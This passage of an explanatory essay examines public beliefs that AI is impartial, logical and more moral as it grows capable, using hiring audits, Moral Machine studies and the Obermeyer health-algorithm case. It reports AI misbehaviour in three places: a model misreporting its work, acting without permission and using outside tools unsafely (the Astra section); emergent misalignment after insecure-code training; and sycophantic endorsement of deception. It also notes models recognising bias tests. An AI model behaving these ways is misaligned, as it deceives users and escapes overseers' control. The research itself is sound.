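The AIMS figures suggest that the effect would be limited even on generous assumptions. If belief in moral machines raised someone's trust in AI by a full standard deviation, and if the larger coefficients, from the model without perceived risk, were the causal effects of trust, average support for slowing AI would fall from 4.79 to 4.21 on a seven-point scale. That is a drop of about 0.58 points (0.37 × the standard deviation of 1.56). Average support for bans would fall from 4.71 to about 4.07. Both would still be above the midpoint of 4, although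 a shift of that size could matter in a close vote.

The evidence on coldness is slightly more direct. In Bigman and Gray's studies, participants who saw less of a mind in a computer were generally less willing to let it decide on matters such as parole. It is unknown whether people who see less of a mind in machines are also more likely to support safety standards or a slower pace of development. Someone who finds machines heartless could easily want them kept out of parole hearings but see no need to regulate the companies that use them to design drugs.

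## How well do these beliefs match AI systems, and do people correct them?

Applying the same rule to everyone doesn't make a machine impartial, though some people believe it does. Hospitals in the United States used a program that applied one rule to all patients to choose who should get extra help with complex illnesses. In 2019, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues found that it systematically underestimated the needs of Black patients.

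### How a consistent rule carries bias

The program was supposed to find the sickest patients, but it predicted how much each patient's care would cost and treated the cost as a measure of need. In an invented example, two patients are equally ill. The first has good insurance and sees specialists regularly, so her care costs $12,000 a year. The second struggles to get appointments and referrals, so hers costs $8,000. The program learns from past records and correctly predicts next year's costs for both. The hospital offers extra help to everyone with predicted costs above $10,000, so only the first patient gets it.

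This procedure doesn't use race, and the threshold is the same for everyone. But as *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* explains, hospitals and insurers had historically spent less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients, so the program gave Black patients lower scores for the same level of illness. Testing the program's accuracy wouldn't have revealed this bias, because it predicted costs equally well for both groups, according to *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care*.

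*Ethical Issues of Digital Twins for Personalized Health Care Service* reports that correcting the algorithm's bias would have raised the share of Black patients among those getting extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. According to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, Obermeyer and colleagues later developed a fairer and more accurate version. However, their findings come from one program at one medical centre.

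Like the Finnish lender's points table, the program was consistent but unfair. Its unfairness doesn't show that doctors would have chosen better without it. The spending records were biased partly because of human decisions, such as whom doctors referred to specialists and how they responded to patients' complaints. To learn whether a machine is more biased than people, researchers have to compare the two on the same task.

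### Language models as recruiters

Hiring allows such a comparison, because economists have long sent employers fictitious applications that differ only in the applicant's name. In a field experiment at 108 of the largest American companies, applicants with distinctively White names got callbacks 1.6 percentage points more often than those with distinctively Black names. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, repeated the exercise with 14 language models in place of employers. They told each model to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" to one candidate at a time. For the race comparison, each model judged 24,024 pairs of candidates identical except for their names.

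| Model | White minus Black callbacks, points | Male minus female callbacks, points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Gemma-4-31B | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.14 (not significant) | +0.11 (not significant) |

GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, was the only model that significantly favoured White or male candidates, and its racial gap was larger than the employers'. The 13 models from 2024 onwards either had no significant racial gap or favoured Black candidates, by up to 3.01 points. Most of these newer models also favoured women, with the largest gap, 5.80 points, in Claude 3 Haiku. Gao and colleagues point out that a screener favouring either group fails to treat applicants equally.

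GPT-5.4-mini's racial gap was close to zero, smaller than the human employers' gap. Of the 13 newer models, 11 had a smaller racial gap than the employers, whichever group the model favoured. This is some evidence for the belief that a recent language model discriminates less by race than a human recruiter. The comparison is imperfect because the employers were filling real jobs, while the models read short, standardised profiles. A gap in percentage points also means more when callbacks are rare. In an older field experiment in Boston and Chicago, a gap of about 3.2 points meant that White applicants got 50% more callbacks than Black applicants.

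An average gap of zero can also hide inconsistent decisions. Every model from 2024 onwards gave the two candidates different answers in at least 547 pairs (2.3 per cent), and Llama-3.1-8B did so in 3,643 pairs (15 per cent). If these differences favour each group about equally often, the average gap is zero, but an individual applicant can still lose a callback because of their name. Some of the differences may be random, because language models can vary their answers slightly even on settings meant to prevent it. Either way, a machine that gives different answers about identical qualifications doesn't follow rules as strictly as people imagine.

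An audit of newer models, *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026), also found little racial bias. It sent 40,726 requests to five models about job applicants, borrowers and emergency patients. The models rated people one at a time, made yes-or-no decisions about them, and ranked them in groups of four. None of the 36 planned comparisons between White people and other groups was significant after correction for the number of tests. In hiring, the data ruled out even a small penalty in the rankings, but in lending and emergency care one that size could have gone undetected.

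When the four applications were identical apart from names that signalled different races, the models ranked them all equal. Asked afterwards what the request was for, the models described it as a check for bias 89 per cent of the time. Because a model could behave well in a test it recognises and worse elsewhere, Vohra and Ravikiran also hid the comparison among applications of varying quality. Only 2 per cent of the models' unprompted explanations then mentioned a bias test, and the rankings still showed no significant racial gap.

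Bias can return when something other than the candidate's name is changed. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) tested six models that anyone can download, and varied the wording of the job advert. "Agentic" language, which stresses qualities such as assertiveness, lowered the models' scores for female candidates. Coded hints that some people weren't welcome lowered scores for non-White candidates much more. On a scale from 0 (no difference) to 1 (every comparison goes the same way), the effect was 0.31 for women and between 0.65 and 0.76 for non-White candidates. The main cause was an explicit label stating the candidate's sex or race. The other two audits conveyed sex and race only through names, so a company that tested its software that way could miss this bias.

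### Do more capable models give more moral answers?

Participants who expected OmegaAI to become more moral as it became more intelligent were judging an imaginary system. Researchers can test a similar idea on real systems with the Moral Machine, a set of dilemmas about a driverless car that can't avoid killing someone. People around the world made 40 million choices about whom the car should spare. The dilemmas vary nine factors, including age, sex, social status and the number of people in danger. Researchers calculate how much each factor changes the chance that a group is spared. If someone spares the young 75 per cent of the time and the old 25 per cent, the score for age is 0.5, which is close to the human score.

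A model therefore has nine scores (m₁ to m₉), and so do humans as a group (h₁ to h₉). The difference between them can be expressed as a single distance:

distance = √[(m₁ − h₁)² + (m₂ − h₂)² + … + (m₉ − h₉)²]

*Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (Takemoto, 2026) reports this distance for 75 versions of language models. The largest had several thousand times as many parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, as the smallest. Larger models were closer to human choices. The distance was roughly proportional to size^−0.10, so it falls by about 21 per cent when a model is ten times larger and by half when it is about 1,000 times larger. Size explained about half of the variation in distance. Models that reason at length before answering were also closer to human choices, especially among the smaller models.

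*Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (Ahmad and Takemoto, 2024), an earlier study of 52 models, found the same link with size among open models, but newer versions weren't always closer to human choices. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet moved closer between versions 3 and 3.5, while Claude Haiku moved further away. Many models also took human preferences to extremes. Humans scored about 0.6 for saving the larger group, but the GPT-4 models scored above 0.9, so they saved the larger group almost every time. This fits the popular expectation that machines are more utilitarian than people, but it isn't true of all language models, because Llama 3.1 8B tended to save the smaller group.

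A model can make choices close to the human average without being moral. On average, people favour those of high social status over those of low status, and fit people over overweight ones. A model that ignored status would be further from this average, although many people would think it more moral. The average also mostly reflects Westerners' choices. A model's answers to dilemmas are at best evidence of moral competence, not of the moral motivation that participants also expected from OmegaAI.

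Myers and Everett accept that more capable models tend to match human moral judgments better, but attribute this largely to safety training. Companies train their models on people's ratings of answers, and hire testers to provoke bad behaviour so that they can correct it.

Takemoto's study can't settle the matter, because nearly all its models had been trained to follow instructions or hold conversations. Models without that training often give unusable answers to the dilemmas. After controlling for size, Takemoto found that newer models were no closer to human choices than older ones, although safety methods had presumably improved. This seems to count against the objection, but 95 per cent of the models came out in 2024 or 2025, which leaves little time for an improvement to show. A better test would measure models of different sizes, each before and after safety training, perhaps with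 questions simple enough for them to answer at both stages.

Myers and Everett also worry that the belief that intelligence alone makes machines moral could become less accurate as more people act on it. People who hold it may see less need to pay for the work that makes current models behave well.

### When ability and conduct come apart

Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) found in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* that a small amount of extra training could make a model behave much worse without making it less intelligent. That should be hard to do if intelligence makes a model moral. They trained language models to write code with security flaws, and the models then behaved badly in conversations that had nothing to do with code, for instance by claiming that AI should enslave humans. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

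The effect depended on what the code seemed to be for. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that in the original experiments it was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and a coding model from the Qwen family. It didn't appear when the researchers trained models on secure code, or on insecure code that the user had requested for teaching. The code requested for teaching was just as insecure, so the flaws alone can't explain the change. One plausible explanation is that a model trained to harm unsuspecting users picks up a general tendency to do harm. If so, different kinds of bad behaviour are linked in these models, and perhaps different kinds of good behaviour are too. But a capable model can evidently have either tendency, as the orthogonality thesis would suggest.

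In September 2026 OpenAI provided another example when it cancelled the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Zeff (2026) reports in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, for *The Wall Street Journal*, that the model was better than the company's earlier ones at writing and at completing difficult tasks without help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was more deceptive than its predecessor, because it wasn't always honest with users about what it had or hadn't done. She said it was also more likely to go ahead with tasks without asking permission, and that it sometimes used outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe. Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* that OpenAI confirmed the decision and said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

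A single model can't refute a general tendency, and OpenAI's next models may be both more capable and better behaved. But the case suggests another reason why capable models look moral. People who judge AI by the chatbots they have used mostly see models that have passed a company's tests. If companies hold back the capable models that behave badly, intelligence and good behaviour will be more strongly correlated among released models than among all the models companies build.

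### Why language models aren't pure logic

The picture of the unemotional calculator suits some software. The hospital program took in numbers and produced a number, and nothing a patient said could change the result. Language models work differently. Developers first train them to predict the next word in enormous amounts of human writing, then adjust them using people's judgments of their answers. A model picks up patterns from people who argue, flatter, panic and hold prejudices, and nobody writes down the rules it uses to answer a question. Its answers can therefore show the same habits, whether or not it feels anything.

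Flattery is a well-documented example. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that 11 language models endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than humans did, even when users described manipulating or deceiving someone. Training on human ratings probably contributes, because people tend to rate agreement highly. Newer models may flatter less. But an adviser that sides with whoever is asking is neither coldly logical nor impartial, since two people who describe the same quarrel from opposite sides may each hear that they were right.

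The order of the options can matter too. In the audit by Vohra and Ravikiran, candidates at the top of the list gained a small advantage, an average of 0.11 places in a ranking of four. A purely logical judge would have given them none, since the order was irrelevant to their merits. The advantage was about twice the largest effect of race or ethnicity on the same rankings, although the difference between the two effects could be due to chance.

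The evidence on framing, or how a question is put, is more mixed. Vohra and Ravikiran describe an earlier study of charitable aid in which the same models favoured minority applicants when rating requests one at a time, but penalised some of them when ranking requests side by side. They themselves found no such reversal in hiring, lending or emergency care. Two rewordings of the instructions also made no significant difference to how the models treated Black and White candidates. So language models sometimes behave as consistently as people expect, but users can't assume they will on a new task without testing.

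### What people conclude from one failure

Hearing about a machine's mistakes might lead people to correct these beliefs, but they may learn the wrong lesson if they judge the machine as they would a person. Marginal Revolution's *How badly do humans misjudge AIs?* (2024) quotes the abstract of a study which found that people infer too much from AI's failures at tasks humans find easy and from its successes at tasks humans find hard. An adult who can't count the letters in a word probably can't do advanced mathematics either, but a language model that miscounts the letters might still manage the mathematics.

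People also draw conclusions about one machine from the failure of another. Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023), in *Algorithmic Transference*, studied this in 13 experiments with 3,724 people in total. In one, participants read a news story about Tammy Dobbs, a woman with cerebral palsy whose state-funded home care in Arkansas fell from 56 hours a week to 32. Some read that an algorithm had recalculated her hours, and others that a person had. Participants then rated how likely a different algorithm, or a different person, was to make wrong calculations in Kentucky. On a seven-point scale, the average rating was 5.32 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the person (d = 0.36). The difference was about the same in a nationally representative sample and among people who worked or had trained in technology.

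Longoni and colleagues think this happens because people see algorithms as more alike than humans are. In another experiment, participants agreed more strongly that the algorithms in different states resembled one another (5.60 out of 7) than that the people doing the same job did (4.46). A mediation analysis was consistent with this explanation. The researchers then tested it by telling some participants that states use different contractors, so their algorithms have little in common. The expected likelihood of another algorithm failing fell from 5.28 to 4.64, which was not significantly different from the figure for a person (4.45).

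Knowing more about AI did not have this effect. In one experiment, participants took a 16-question test about AI and algorithms, and high scorers generalised from an algorithm's failure just as much as low scorers. Knowing that these algorithms came from different contractors was more useful than general knowledge.

Generalising from one algorithm's failure to another is sometimes reasonable. If two states buy the same program, a fault in one is a good reason to worry about the other. Everyone in these experiments read about a failure, so the results don't show how much the news changed anyone's mind. Some participants may have expected algorithms to do badly from the start. In several experiments, the researchers told both groups that 35 to 40 per cent of benefit calculations were wrong, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

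Some parents and expectant parents read that an algorithm had miscalculated family benefits in Michigan, while others read the same about a person. The first group reported a lower likelihood of applying for such benefits in their own state, if an algorithm calculated them there, than the second group did (d = 0.55). Families could therefore go without money they are entitled to because of an error in a program their own state doesn't use.

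Human oversight reassured people. When participants read that the second algorithm would only assist a person who made the final decision, they rated an error as no more likely than when a person worked alone (4.30 and 4.60). They may have been too optimistic about oversight, because people in charge of a computer aid in Skitka's flight simulator followed most of its wrong instructions.

### Telling people how a system works

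Explaining how a machine works can make people judge it more harshly, as Sarial-Abi and Giannetti found when they told participants that a hospital system's training data was unrepresentative. It can also make people more forgiving. In a 2021 study by Berger and colleagues, cited by Longoni and colleagues, people who saw an algorithm make a mistake didn't abandon it faster than they would a human if the algorithm could learn. People often doubt that machines learn from mistakes, so in this case a more accurate picture of the machine increased their reliance on it.

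The effect can depend on the audience, since the reminder of past injustice in hiring made only people from advantaged groups more critical of discriminatory algorithms. These experiments also measured reactions shortly after the explanation. Someone who accepts that a hiring program learned from biased records may still assume a month later that their bank's software is neutral.

Corrections can also become outdated. A person who learned in 2023 that language models favour White men would have been right about GPT-3.5-turbo, but wrong about most of the models Gao and colleagues tested from 2024 onwards. "AI is biased against minorities" generalises about all machines, just as "AI is impartial" does. People would benefit more from learning to ask what a particular program predicts, what data it learned from, and how its decisions compare with those of the people it replaces.

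The belief that intelligence makes machines moral may be harder to correct, because people's experience with chatbots seems to confirm it. Newer chatbots are usually both more capable and polite, and users cannot tell from a conversation how much of the good behaviour comes from safety training. Myers and Everett did not test whether explaining this would change their participants' expectations. Researchers could tell half of a group how companies train models to behave well and what happened when Betley and colleagues trained models on insecure code, then ask everyone to rate OmegaAI before and after its breakthrough. If the explanation works, the informed half should still expect OmegaAI to get better at moral reasoning, but expect a smaller rise in its motivation to do right than the other half does.
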